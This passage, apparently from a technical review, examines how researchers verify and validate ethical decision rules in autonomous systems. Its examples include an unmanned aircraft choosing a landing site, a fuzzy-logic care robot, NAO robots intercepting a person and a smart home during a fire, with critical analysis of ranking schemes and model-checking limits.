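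Other researchers have used AJPF to explore the program and then passed the resulting model to SPIN or PRISM, though Yang and Holvoet note that the largest case in that comparison had only 408 states. Their own method starts from vGOAL, a language for specifying the decisions of autonomous systems. A translator generates a model from the specification, and an established model checker searches that model. They prove that the model behaves as the specification does, and they tested the method on a logistics system with three mobile robots. The method is faster, but it relies on a different assumption, that the translator implements the proven method correctly.

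AJPF is still used even though it is slow. *Safe-ROS* uses it to check a BDI agent that performs a robot's safety function. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the checking happens off-line, so it does not slow the agent down in operation. If a program's plans are fixed, a nine-hour check inconveniences the developers but does not endanger the aircraft. The checking time becomes a limitation if the agent receives new plans during an emergency and nobody has verified how it handles plans of that kind.

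### From yes or no to how often

The four properties are either true or false in every run. A regulator would also want to know how often the aircraft will have to take its graver options. Suppose, for illustration, that the right turn works in 90% of encounters, and that the left turn works in half of the rest. Then the agent will reach its third attempt in

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

or 5% of encounters. Probabilistic model checking, which the VEC123 team tried with PRISM in 2011, automates such calculations. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe 25 years of growth in its techniques and applications. It arrived later in BDI programming, where most verification, as Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, observe, can show whether an intention completes but not how probable this is.

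Archibald, Sevegnani and Xu (2025), in *Modelling and verifying BDI agents under uncertainty*, make the agent's beliefs uncertain as well. For each belief, their agent stores one number for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against. It holds the belief if the first number is larger, holds the opposite if the second is larger, and holds neither if they are equal. This would help an aircraft that loses sight of an intruder. If the sensor stopped detecting the intruder, the earlier evidence would remain, and the agent would still believe the intruder was there until it received evidence that the intruder had gone.

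The main example is a robotic submarine that must find a pipeline, survey it and report back. It can work close to the seabed, where it sees better but seaweed may block its thrusters, or higher up. The best strategy is to search for the pipe close to the seabed, then move up for the survey and the report. The submarine then finds the pipe with probability 0.9 and keeps its thrusters working with probability 0.9, so it completes its plans with probability 0.81. The program counts the task as complete once it has sent the report, but the transmission succeeds 90% of the time, so the probability that the submarine also believes its report has arrived is only 0.73. A developer who checked only whether the plans finish would overestimate the mission's success.

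The problem of scale remains when a model includes probabilities. The submarine model has 211 states and took 170 seconds to build, but checking the property took less than one second. In a second test, a drone surveys patches of land for flooding after a storm. As the researchers added patches, the number of states grew exponentially, and so did the build time, which rose from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours. Each check still took less than a hundredth of a second.

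In *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents*, Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025) therefore propose building the model once, before the system operates. A monitor then follows the agent's decisions and updates the model, so recalculating the chance of success after each event takes little computation. An aircraft could in principle recalculate its chance of success when its right turn fails. Farrell and colleagues reject the quicker method of estimating the probabilities from a sample of simulated runs, because it gives up the guarantee that comes from exploring every run. They have not yet published results on speed or scale. Their method requires the model to contain all of the agent's possible behaviour before deployment, whereas an Ethan agent gets its emergency plans from the planner in flight.

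## Landing with low fuel and whether the policy is right

In Ethan's third scenario, an unmanned aircraft receives a "fuel low" alert and tries to land. If the agent cannot find a safe site, it asks the planner for new plans, as it does when the brakes fail. The planner returns three, and Dennis and colleagues list the concerns that each would violate:

| Landing site | Concerns violated | Ranks |
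|---|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure, objects on the ground, 500-foot rule, own aircraft | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people | People, 500-foot rule | 5, 2 |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure, 500-foot rule | 4, 2 |

The agent compares the plans' violations, starting with the highest rank. Only the field with people has a violation of rank 5, so it is the worst site. The other two are equal at rank 4. At rank 3 the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road.

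As in the runway case, adding up the ranks would be a poor substitute for this order. The totals are 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road, so an agent that chose the lowest total would still land on the road. But if a lorry blocked the road, that agent would land among the people to spare the power lines, whereas Ethan would choose the power lines.

However, the result depends on only one ethical judgement in the ranking, that hitting people is worse than damaging infrastructure, and few people would dispute it. A landing near the power lines would violate everything that a landing on the road would, plus two more concerns, so the road is better under any ranking. All three landings break the 500-foot rule, so that rule cannot affect the choice.

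The choice is more sensitive to the judgment that the road is empty. If the planner allowed for the possibility of a car coming round a bend and added the concern about people to the road, the road would have ranks 5, 4 and 2, and the field with power lines would become the best site. A person or system has to judge from the air whether the road is empty and will stay empty. Researchers have since tried using vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, for this task.

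### Every combination of sites

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher returned to this scenario and added a fourth site, an empty field where a landing violates nothing. They had the model checker try every combination of available sites to check that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available, with equivalent checks for the sites further down the list.

Their 2024 account uses the four general concerns of the original policy: people, animals, the aircraft itself and property. It marks both the power lines and the road as damage to property. Four sites that may each be available or not give 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations, and the policy as described leads to these choices:

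| Available sites | Combinations | Most ethical choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| Road and power lines, but no empty field | 2 | Road and power lines are equal |
| Road, but no empty field or power lines | 2 | Road |
| Power lines, but no empty field or road | 2 | Power lines |
| Only the field with people | 1 | Field with people |
| None | 1 | No plan |

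The tie in the second row is new. Under the detailed 2013 ranks, the road is better than the power lines, but under the coarser concerns they are equal. An agent that broke ties by taking the first plan in the list would fly towards the power lines, which both papers list first. The model-checked program may have kept the finer concerns. Even so, two descriptions of the same scenario by overlapping teams differ on two of the sixteen cases, only because they divide the concerns differently.

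The check is exhaustive only for these four sites. None of them has animals on it, for example, so the check doesn't show whether the aircraft would hit a cow or a road sign if it had to hit one of them.

### Following the policy and having the right policy

Dennis and Fisher use the landing scenario to separate two kinds of property that developers can check. Some are used for verification, which establishes that the program follows its ethical policy, usually by showing that it always picks the least unethical option under that policy. Others are used for validation, which establishes that the policy is right by describing a situation in which people agree what the aircraft should do and checking that it does so. The landing check is validation, although it uses the same model checker as the proofs about the intruder aircraft.

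Suppose a programmer swaps the ranks of people and infrastructure by mistake. The agent will now land in the field with people to spare an empty road. A proof that it always picks the best plan under its policy will still succeed, because landing among people is the best plan under the mistaken policy. But developers could also check a property like this one:

□(A land(peopleField) → ¬B available(road))

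This property means that the aircraft never lands in the field where there are people while it believes the road is available. The model checker would find a violation at once. The reversed ranks in the printed runway program are an error of this kind, and one scenario with an obvious answer would have exposed them.

People can agree with every line of a policy and still miss what the lines imply together, so a developer may need to validate a ranking even if the people it affects approve it. Supporters of explicit policies count such approval as an advantage, since the approved system would then be correct by construction. Dennis and Fisher disagree because of their own experience with a smart home whose values looked sensible on paper but kept it from evacuating people during a fire.

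Testing with scenarios also lets developers leave out the many ethical dilemmas that have no agreed answer and use only situations where the answer is clear. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one person. Dennis and Fisher point out that slight changes in the presentation of such cases greatly change how people judge them. However, a mediocre policy will probably get the clear cases right too. In the landing study, the researchers also supplied both the policy and the expected answers, so the check showed that the policy produces the behaviour they wanted but did not examine what pilots, regulators or people living near the power lines would want.

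Dennis and Fisher also consider systems that learn a ranking from their users. They suggest that such a system could check its new ranking against standard scenarios while in service and raise a warning if the users' preferences conflict with ordinary ethics. For an aircraft, this check could detect that an operator had moved "do not damage own aircraft" to the top of the list. Someone would still have to write the standard scenarios, and that person's judgement would limit how other people could rank the principles.

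Neither kind of check tests whether the agent's beliefs are true. The 2013 paper concludes that developers can be certain the agent will always make the most ethical choices. The journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), claims only that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

### What a strict ranking leaves out

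Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not to what degree. A plan that risks hitting one person therefore has the same annotation as one that risks hitting fifty. A scraped road surface and a severed power line both count as one violation of rank 4. An almost certain collision also counts the same as a barely possible one, provided the planner lists both.

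The following illustration uses invented numbers. An aircraft low on fuel can reach two sites:

- **A large field.** One walker is at the far edge, and the chance of hitting the walker is one in a million.
- **A field crossed by a main power line.** Nobody is there, but the aircraft will certainly cut the line. Repairs will cost £2 million and 20,000 homes will lose electricity for a day.

The planner flags a concern about people (rank 5) for the large field and a concern about infrastructure (rank 4) for the other field. Ethan compares them at rank 5 and flies into the power line.

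Suppose there is also a chance of one in 10,000 that the power cut kills somebody, such as a patient who depends on medical equipment at home. The expected number of deaths is then

large field: 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 0.000001

power line: 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001

The policy puts people first, but the agent has chosen the site with a hundred times as many expected deaths, because the concern is about colliding with people and a death caused by a power cut is not a collision. Even if the power cut could not kill anyone, the choice would be hard to defend, because spending £2 million to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death amounts to £2 trillion per death avoided.

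A designer could tell the planner to ignore any risk below a threshold, such as one in 10,000. The aircraft would then land safely in the large field. But the threshold would be part of the planner and would not appear in the ethical policy or the proofs about the agent. A risk of one in 9,000 would also still count the same as a risk of nine in ten.

Another option is to split the concerns, so that "likely collision with a crowd" and "remote chance of slight injury to one person" have separate ranks. With three levels each for likelihood, severity and the number affected, each of the landing scenario's five concerns would become 27, and the designers would have to rank all 135. Hardly anyone could then read the policy and say whether they agreed with it.

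### Why a designer might still prefer a ranking

The best argument for a short ranking is that it is easy to read. A regulator can read five lines, object to one, and know what would change if the designers moved it. If the aircraft damages a power line, an investigator can name the concern that made the other sites worse. With a formula that adds up weighted harms, the investigator would have to work out which of many numbers determined the choice.

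Using a ranking also requires knowing only which harms are possible, so the designers do not have to invent those numbers. The illustration above depends on chances of one in a million and one in 10,000, and an aircraft with a few minutes of fuel has no good way to estimate either. If its estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand, a calculation of expected harm could favour the wrong field.

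But a strict ranking still weighs one harm against another. It treats any risk to a person, however small, as worse than any amount of damage to infrastructure. This is a much stronger claim than "people matter more than property", and the people who approve the list may think they are agreeing only to the weaker one. A strict ranking is reasonable when the harms are about equally likely, as on the runway, where each direction leads straight into something. It is hard to justify when one harm is certain and the other is very unlikely, and a landing agent with several distant fields to choose from will often face that situation.

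### Grading the violations

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a later system that rates the danger of an outcome from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with a low-speed collision rated 4. These ratings distinguish a minor collision from a death, which a single concern about collisions does not. Designers must be careful with arithmetic, because a program that added the ratings would treat five low-speed collisions as equal to two deaths.

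*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) goes further and grades the conditions of the rules themselves. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Its example is a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them if the user is dressed, or if the user is undressed and highly distressed. If the user is undressed but not highly distressed, it keeps them closed to protect the user's privacy.

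"Dressed" and "highly distressed" are both matters of degree. To define "dressed", the user gives each kind of garment a value, for example 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.8 for a nightgown and 1 for a dress. The robot adds up the highest value from each category and compares the sum with a threshold the user has set, here 0.8. A top and trousers come to 0.9, so the user is dressed. In another example, one sock and a hat come to 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23, so the user is not dressed.

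Assadi and Inverardi call these values possibilities and contrast them with probabilities. In winter a user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but the sundress contributes far more to her being dressed. Because only the highest value in a category counts, a second pair of socks adds nothing.

For distress, the robot measures age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and works out how well each reading fits labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". Rules then connect combinations of labels to a level of distress. For instance, if the user is old and the other three readings are high, distress is high. (The paper counts up to 243 rules, but four inputs with three labels each make 81 combinations, and the printed procedure goes through those 81.) The robot combines the rules in a weighted average:

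D* = Σ(w<sub>i</sub> × D<sub>i</sub>) / Σw<sub>i</sub>

D<sub>i</sub> is the distress level that rule i gives, which is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is the fit of the reading that fits rule i worst. In the paper's example, D* is 0.635, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains.

The threshold is open to question. Assadi and Inverardi justify it by saying that "high" dominates "medium" above 0.6. Under their formula, though, if only medium and high rules contribute, a result of 0.635 means that the medium rules have 55% of the weight:

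0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635

The high rules would outweigh the medium ones only above 0.65, so the robot exposes an undressed person to view when the readings fit "medium" slightly better than "high". A ranking can't make such fine distinctions, but this kind of mistake would be easier to see in one.

Fuzzy norms partly answer the objections to Ethan. They help with severity, since a planner could score a landing 0.1 for scraping a road and 0.9 for severing a power line. They help less with the other two problems. The remote chance of hitting the walker is a matter of probability, which Assadi and Inverardi deliberately set aside. Their rule of taking the highest value makes sense for socks, but a planner that applied it to casualties would treat fifty injured people as no worse than one.

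Someone also has to choose the numbers. The user of a care robot is the natural authority on whether she feels dressed in a nightgown, but nobody has the same standing to say how bad a severed power line is. The robot must eventually either open the curtains or leave them closed, so it still needs a sharp threshold, and a user with a score of 0.59 gets the opposite treatment from a user with 0.61. Assadi and Inverardi say that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions remain unexplored, and their own case study presents the procedure and its outcome without the full calculation.

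### A drone over a football stadium

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023), in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, study a similar emergency using numbers instead of ranks. A drone is above a football stadium during a match, and its battery will run out within seconds. It can crash into the stadium and harm players and spectators, or climb above 500 feet and collide with a small civilian aircraft carrying passengers, though the aircraft might survive. They also describe a milder version, close to the low-fuel scenario, in which the drone has time to land but must choose between people, animals and a public road with power lines.

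Each action has one consequence, and the engineer gives each consequence a whole number called its utility. A negative utility means that the consequence involves some harm. Two ethical principles then determine which actions the drone may take. If c(a) is the consequence of action a, and u is its utility, the principles are:

Utilitarian: a is permitted ⇔ u(c(a)) ≥ u(c(b)) for every available action b

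Do no harm: a is permitted ⇔ u(c(a)) ≥ 0

Like Ethan, the utilitarian principle always permits at least one action. If both crashes have negative utility, the do-no-harm principle permits neither, so it cannot help choose between them when the drone will come down anyway.

The utilitarian principle here ranks actions and does not calculate expected harm. Each action has exactly one consequence, and the drone takes the action with the highest utility, so only the order of the utilities matters. Utilities of −1 and −2 lead to the same choice as −1 and −1,000. The drone's choice in the dilemma therefore follows the engineer's own ranking of the outcomes. The chance that the civilian aircraft survives a collision cannot be included as a second possible outcome, so the engineer can only allow for it by making the utility of that collision less negative.

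Abeywickrama and Ramchurn recognise that people's biases can enter through these numbers. They recommend taking the comparisons from safety regulations or codes of conduct, such as the humanitarian code for drones. These documents can support broad judgements, such as that harming people is worse than losing a drone, but they are unlikely to compare a stadium with a passenger aircraft.

### Checking a team of people and drones

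The drone belongs to a team that searches a disaster area. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn model two such teams with 11 agents in total: three drones, three "bronze" commanders who watch the video and can take manual control, two "silver" commanders who assign tasks from a base, two planning programs, and one agent for the environment, including wind and rain.

They describe all of these in the language of MCMAS, a model checker for systems with several agents. For each agent, the description lists its possible states, its actions, the actions it may take in each state, and how its state changes in response to its own and others' actions. MCMAS then checks formulas such as

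AG(p → AX q)

which means that on every path and at every moment, if p is true then q is true in the next state. One formula of this form requires that when the drone has evaluated the consequences of the stadium dilemma in a certain way, it moves to the matching list of permitted actions. This is verification in Dennis and Fisher's sense, because the formula connects the drone's judgement to its options and doesn't test whether the judgement is right.

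Other formulas concern authority. In one dilemma, a failing drone can crash into the team's own hangar, which holds important equipment, or into a public car park. It must ask the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar, and if the commander refuses, it crashes into the car park. One formula failed in a run where the commander had refused, and the engineer used the trace from MCMAS to find the reason. The formulas guarantee that a person decides, but that person has an interest in saving the hangar, and the owners of the parked cars have no say.

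With 11 agents and 31 formulas, the model had about 7 × 10<sup>38</sup> reachable states, and the run took 9.5 seconds. AJPF took more than twice as long to check one property of Ethan's far smaller example. MCMAS is fast because it represents huge sets of states with compact logical structures. The method can therefore handle a team, but the number of states doesn't measure ethical difficulty. The stadium dilemma itself still has two actions, and most of the states probably come from combining the many situations that 11 agents can be in.

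MCMAS can also step through the model and show the engineer which actions the drone may and may not take, and why. In a communication dropout, for example, the utilitarian principle favours crashing and damaging only the drone over waiting unreasonably long for the signal to return. The engineer who chose the utilities also judges whether the model has resolved the dilemma correctly. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn admit that this may not be the best arrangement and call for an independent measure. Dennis and Fisher's scenarios could form part of that measure if someone other than the engineer wrote them.

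### What the model leaves out

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn say the main difference between their work and the work on Ethan is that Dennis and her colleagues apply model checking to the implementation. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) presents checking the implementation as an advantage of program model checkers, and a drone's software may indeed differ from its model in MCMAS.

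A model written by hand can miss faults like those found in earlier programs. VEC123's agent kept an old fuel level because one plan lacked a deed that deleted it. An engineer modelling that agent by hand would probably have written "the agent reads the fuel level", and the model would have been correct despite the fault in the program. A model can also contain a simplification that no real system shares. In the MCMAS language, every agent can observe every other agent's actions immediately. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn question how realistic this is and say they rely on it only where agents have to coordinate. But coordination fails in a communication dropout, and one of their formulas requires the silver commander to order the other drone to stop in the next state after contact is lost.

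Engineers can check a model before anyone has written the software, when a bad rule is still easy to change. A model is also the only way to include the commanders in the check, because a person has no program for AJPF to run. Any model of a person will be crude, however. The paper mentions commanders who are tired or have too many drones to watch, but a formula that requires a decision in the next state assumes that the commander always answers at once. A drone over a stadium with seconds of battery left would need a rule for what to do if no answer came.

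## A robot that predicts harm to a person before acting

Ethan compares plans using labels from a planner and cannot detect a missing label. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool tried a different approach on small ground robots. The robot simulates each task it could do next, and a BDI agent receives the predicted outcomes as beliefs. The plans need no labels, but the agent depends on the simulator's accuracy.

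### The consequence engine

The simulator comes from an earlier system without a BDI agent. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that uses a consequence engine to predict the consequences of its own actions and of people's actions. According to *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), the engine's simulator contains a model of the world's current state, a model of the robot, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. A separate evaluator judges the predicted outcomes.

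Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot is safe if it stands still or turns left. If it turns right, it will probably bump into the person, but the bump might keep the person out of the hole. A rule against collisions would forbid that turn. So the engine first checks whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. If not, it takes the action with the least dangerous outcome for the person.

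The team tested this with e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One had the engine, and another stood in for the person and drove straight towards a virtual hole. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, reports that the first robot intercepted the second in every run. The team then sent two stand-ins towards the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save one, but it sometimes started towards the first, detected the second, and changed course, which left too little time to save either. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing between two people.

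In 2015, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a small language of their own so that AJPF could check it. They ran it in simulation on a 5 × 5 grid. This version keeps the actions that do the least harm to people and then, among those, the ones that do the least harm to the robot. In one check, the team gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 cases. Using AJPF, they confirmed that the engine selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if every other action does so too.

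One of the two people on the grid never fell into the hole, but the other still fell in with a probability of 0.72. The robot first moved to a far corner, as near to its goal as it could safely get, which put the hole between it and the second person. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot reject a move for leaving the robot in a bad position. The results also differed greatly from those of the e-pucks, mainly because the robot on the grid could reach any square in a single step. A proof that the engine ranks outcomes correctly is therefore weak evidence of how many people it will save.

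### Predictions become beliefs

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the method to NAO robots, which are small walking humanoids. Their program combined the predicted outcomes of each action into a single desirability score. In *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) replaced the score with a BDI agent. They accept that a score is quick to calculate, but say that people find it hard to see why one action beat another and that arbitrary numbers give a model checker too many cases to search.

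The robot's ethical layer sits between the part of its controller that proposes tasks, such as walking to an object, and the part that turns a task into movements. The layer contains a simulator, a planner, the BDI agent and a recorder. The team wrote the agent in BDIPython, a library they developed because roboticists commonly program in Python. The agent has beliefs and rules but no goals, since it only selects among tasks that other components propose.

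An Ethan agent starts ethical reasoning when it has no ordinary plans left, whereas this layer checks every task before the robot carries it out. The layer also uses more detailed information, because its simulator predicts distances, such as how close the person will come to danger, while a label in Ethan records only that a plan may violate a concern. The designers still do some labelling, because they have to tell the simulator which objects are dangerous.

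As a test code of ethics, the team used the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction. They chose the laws because they are simple and well known, and acknowledged their shortcomings. In order of priority, with the distance that the agent uses to apply each one, the laws are:

| Law | What the agent compares |
|---|---|
| 1. Do not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm | Person's distance from danger |
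| 2. Obey human orders | Robot's distance from the place it was ordered to go |
| 3. Protect yourself | Robot's distance from danger |

The agent compares two tasks on the first law, and moves to the next law only if they are equal. Each distance has a threshold. If only one task meets it, the agent prefers that task, and if neither does, it prefers the less bad one. If both meet it, they count as equal, so a task that leaves the person three metres from danger has no advantage over one that leaves the person two metres away. Ethan's ranking has no such allowance for differences too small to matter.

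### From a predicted path to an interception

In the main experiment, a second NAO robot stands in for the person. The two robots start on one side of a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with a dangerous object A and a safe object B on the other side. The stand-in walks towards A, and the ethical robot's goal is B.

1. The robot's controller proposes two tasks, walking to A and walking to B. The ethical layer extends a line in the stand-in's direction of travel and assumes that it is heading for the object nearest the line, which is A.
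2. The simulator predicts the outcome of both tasks. In each case the stand-in comes too close to A. The agent forms the belief that it needs other tasks, and this belief triggers a rule that calls the planner.
3. The planner proposes three points on the stand-in's predicted path. The first is the earliest point that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along.
4. The simulator scores all five tasks.
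5. The agent compares them. Only the first two interception points keep the stand-in at least 1.5 metres from A. Nobody has given the robot an order, so the second law makes no difference. Both points bring the robot itself closer to A than its threshold allows, and the agent selects the first because it keeps the robot further away.
6. The robot walks towards that point. The stand-in stops when the robot comes within half a metre, and the robot then goes on to B.

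The simulator's estimates of how long the movements would take were wrong, so the robot met the stand-in from the side instead of on its path. The interception still worked because the layer kept recalculating and the 1.5-metre threshold left a margin around the danger zone, which had a one-metre radius.

The rescue also depended on the stand-in being programmed to stop for obstacles. A real person might step around the robot. The layer also treats anyone standing still as safe, so a real person who stopped might walk on towards A once the robot had left, and the robot would have to intercept them again.

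### One trial of each experiment

Bremner and colleagues ran five experiments with the same controllers:

| Experiment | Stand-in | Robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stays still | A, its own goal | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stays still | A, by order | Went to A |
| Save human | Walks to A | B, its own goal | Intercepted, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Walks to A | A, by order | Intercepted, then went to A |
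| Save human, extra rules | Walks to A | B, its own goal | Intercepted, then went to B |

The last experiment added two rules below Asimov's three. If the person is far from danger, the robot should prefer an interception point where it will wait longer, which allows for errors in the predicted times. If the person is close to danger, it should prefer a shorter walk, because a walking NAO may fall over. With the extra waiting time, the robot met the stand-in directly on its path. The interception also happened much closer to the danger. The team had reduced the danger zone's radius to half a metre to make the rules work in such a small arena.

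Bremner and colleagues report a single demonstration trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several. Their results show that the layer can work, but not how often it succeeds. None of the experiments put two people in danger. In that situation, the e-puck had saved nobody in 14 of 33 runs.

The layer reassessed the tasks about once a second. The team found by experiment that this was fast enough to react without overloading the robot's controller, but they do not report how long a single decision took. The rate was ample because the robots moved slowly. In one second, the stand-in walked about 2 centimetres and the ethical robot about 4.

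### Explaining what the robot did and what it would refuse to do

The three adjectives in the paper's title are requirements for ethical reasoning in robots. "Proactive" means that the robot can act on its own initiative when doing nothing might break an ethical principle, which a governor that only vetoes actions cannot do. The interception points serve this purpose. The 2014 robot instead evaluated every position in its small arena, which Bremner and colleagues doubt is possible in most settings. "Transparent" means that the people concerned can inspect the reasoning and, ideally, get an explanation they understand. "Verifiable" means that someone can check that the system respects the values it reasons about, especially safety.

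For transparency, the layer has a recorder that the team calls an ethical black box, modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. At each update it stores the time, the positions of the robots, the tasks and their predicted scores, the agent's beliefs, the rule the agent used and the result of each comparison. The team reconstructed the decisions in the experiments from these logs. For the interception, an investigator could see from the log that the first two points both kept the stand-in safe but endangered the robot, and that the first endangered it less. If the agent had used a single score, the investigator could see only that one number was higher than another. Bremner and colleagues do not report whether anyone outside the team could follow the logs.

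A log can be used to explain only past actions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, a proposal dated October 2022, describes a system that can also explain why a robot would refuse an action. All the system's information goes through a BDI agent and a component called the Explainer. In the paper's example, a wheeled robot measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. If an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, the Explainer uses stored information to report that the sensors detected an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector can also ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The Explainer then has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, and reports that X is closer to a waste drum than the rules allow.

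This "dry run" would let a regulator test a safety rule without putting the robot near a drum. Each dry run covers only one question, so it complements model checking rather than replacing it. The architecture has not been built, and agents would probably need changes to their reasoning cycle to do dry runs. The proposal also recommends shorter explanations in emergencies, when a long answer could take up time needed to prevent an accident.

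### Every ordering of two or three tasks

For the proof, the team translated the Python agent automatically into a model that AJPF could search. The model checker did not run the simulator. It supplied the results of the comparisons itself and tried every possibility. For each law, the first of two tasks may be better, the second may be better, or they may be equal. Here is the property for the first law:

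□(B current_task(task1) → ¬P(task2 ≺<sub>hd</sub> task1))

P marks a result that the Python code has calculated, and task2 ≺<sub>hd</sub> task1 means that task 2 is safer for the person. The formula therefore requires that whenever the agent selects task 1, task 2 is not safer for the person. The paper swaps the two tasks, which would forbid the agent from selecting the safer task. Its formula for the third law also swaps the danger to the robot with the danger to the person. The written explanations are correct, and the team presumably checked the correct formulas.

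With two tasks, checking each property took 43 to 52 seconds and involved 1,192 states. With three, the team stopped the search after a week. The model checker had found circular orderings in which the agent selected nothing, so the team added the assumption that if one task is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Checking each property then took between 64 and 76 hours and involved about 1.7 million states. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues argue informally that real distances satisfy the assumption, and suggest a monitor that would detect during operation if an assumption failed.

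The team considers three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But the agent in the experiment compared five, including the two from the controller, so the proof does not cover the choice it made. Three laws with three possible results each give 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 cases for every pair of tasks. Three tasks form three pairs and five tasks form ten, so the number of cases before ruling out inconsistent ones rises from

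27<sup>3</sup> = 19,683 to 27<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>

A general proof that the comparison works for any number of tasks would be more practical than a longer search.

The proof also does not cover the simulator's accuracy. Suppose a person is walking towards A, but their line of travel passes slightly closer to B. The layer will treat B as the person's destination and will not call the planner. The robot will let the person walk into danger, and every property will still hold. Dennis and Fisher add in their 2024 paper that the proof did not establish whether the people affected would agree with the order of priorities.

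Some harms are difficult to simulate. Dennis and Fisher pointed out in 2018 that a simulator can predict whether somebody will be hurt, but cannot establish a risk to a person's free will. This matters less for an aircraft in an emergency, since most of Ethan's concerns are about collisions and distances.

### What an aircraft would need

A simulator could have corrected at least one of the labels in the Ethan scenarios by showing that a left turn may lead to a collision if the intruder turns right late.

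One decision per second might even be fast enough. In the head-on encounter at 100 knots worked out earlier, the agent would have 59 seconds and so about 59 decisions. The harder problem is predicting far enough ahead. If the sensor misjudged the intruder's heading by 3 degrees, the predicted position after the intruder had flown 10,000 feet would be wrong by

10,000 × tan 3° ≈ 524 feet

which is more than the 500 feet that VEC123 had to keep. Over a two-metre walk in the arena, the same error is about 10 centimetres, well within the team's half-metre margin. Repeated predictions would reduce the error as the aircraft got closer, but by then fewer manoeuvres would be left.

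The robots also had advantages that an aircraft lacks. Four cameras around the arena tracked their positions 30 times a second, while an aircraft must rely largely on its own sensors. The NAOs could stop within half a metre of each other, and a simulation that moved them in straight lines was good enough. An aircraft in forward flight cannot stop, and a simulator that ignores the time it takes to turn will overestimate the separation, as the first model of VEC123 did.

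Other aircraft are probably the hardest part to model. The ethical layer assumes that a person walks in a straight line to one of two known objects, but a pilot may hold course, obey the Rules of the Air, or copy the unmanned aircraft's turn, as the intruder in Ethan's scenario did. The simulator could run each manoeuvre against each of these responses, but the agent compares only one predicted distance for each law. If the designers used the worst prediction, almost every manoeuvre might appear to end in a collision, leaving the agent little basis for choosing. If they used the most likely prediction, the agent would assume a competent pilot and could fail in the kind of encounter where it needs ethical reasoning.

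## The smart home that did not evacuate and the change of ethical theory

The agents described so far compare their options by priorities their designers fixed in advance. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, an agent system in which a developer can swap the ethical theory and the values can change with the situation. Juno puts HERA, an existing program that can reason by several philosophical theories, inside a BDI reasoning cycle that AJPF can check.

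The test case is a smart home that can control the lights, switch on a games console and evacuate the house in a fire. As with an aircraft that is running out of fuel, doing nothing is not safe.

### The principle of double effect

One theory available in Juno is the principle of double effect, which has roots in Catholic theology and applies to actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, a person may cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not use the harm as a means to the good. Just-war theory applies the same principle to civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend.

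To make this computable, the developer gives each action and consequence a utility, u, and lists the consequences that each action is intended to have. Dennis and Fisher set out five conditions in their 2024 paper, and an action a is permissible only if it meets all of them:

1. The action itself is not bad: u(a) ≥ 0.
2. No intended consequence c is bad: u(c) ≥ 0.
3. At least one intended consequence is good: u(c) > 0.
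4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: if x causes y and u(x) < 0, then u(y) < 0.
5. The consequences are good on balance: Σu(c) > 0, counting every consequence that occurs.

Here, "x causes y" means that x and y both occur and that y would not have occurred without x. The program tests this by making x false, leaving the rest of the situation unchanged, and working out whether y still happens.

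### A fire at night

The same paper describes a fault the researchers encountered while developing the smart home. In their simplified model, if the lights are on or it is daylight, people can see. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger. The lights being on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10.

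If a fire breaks out at night, the house has four options:

| Option | Do people get out? | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
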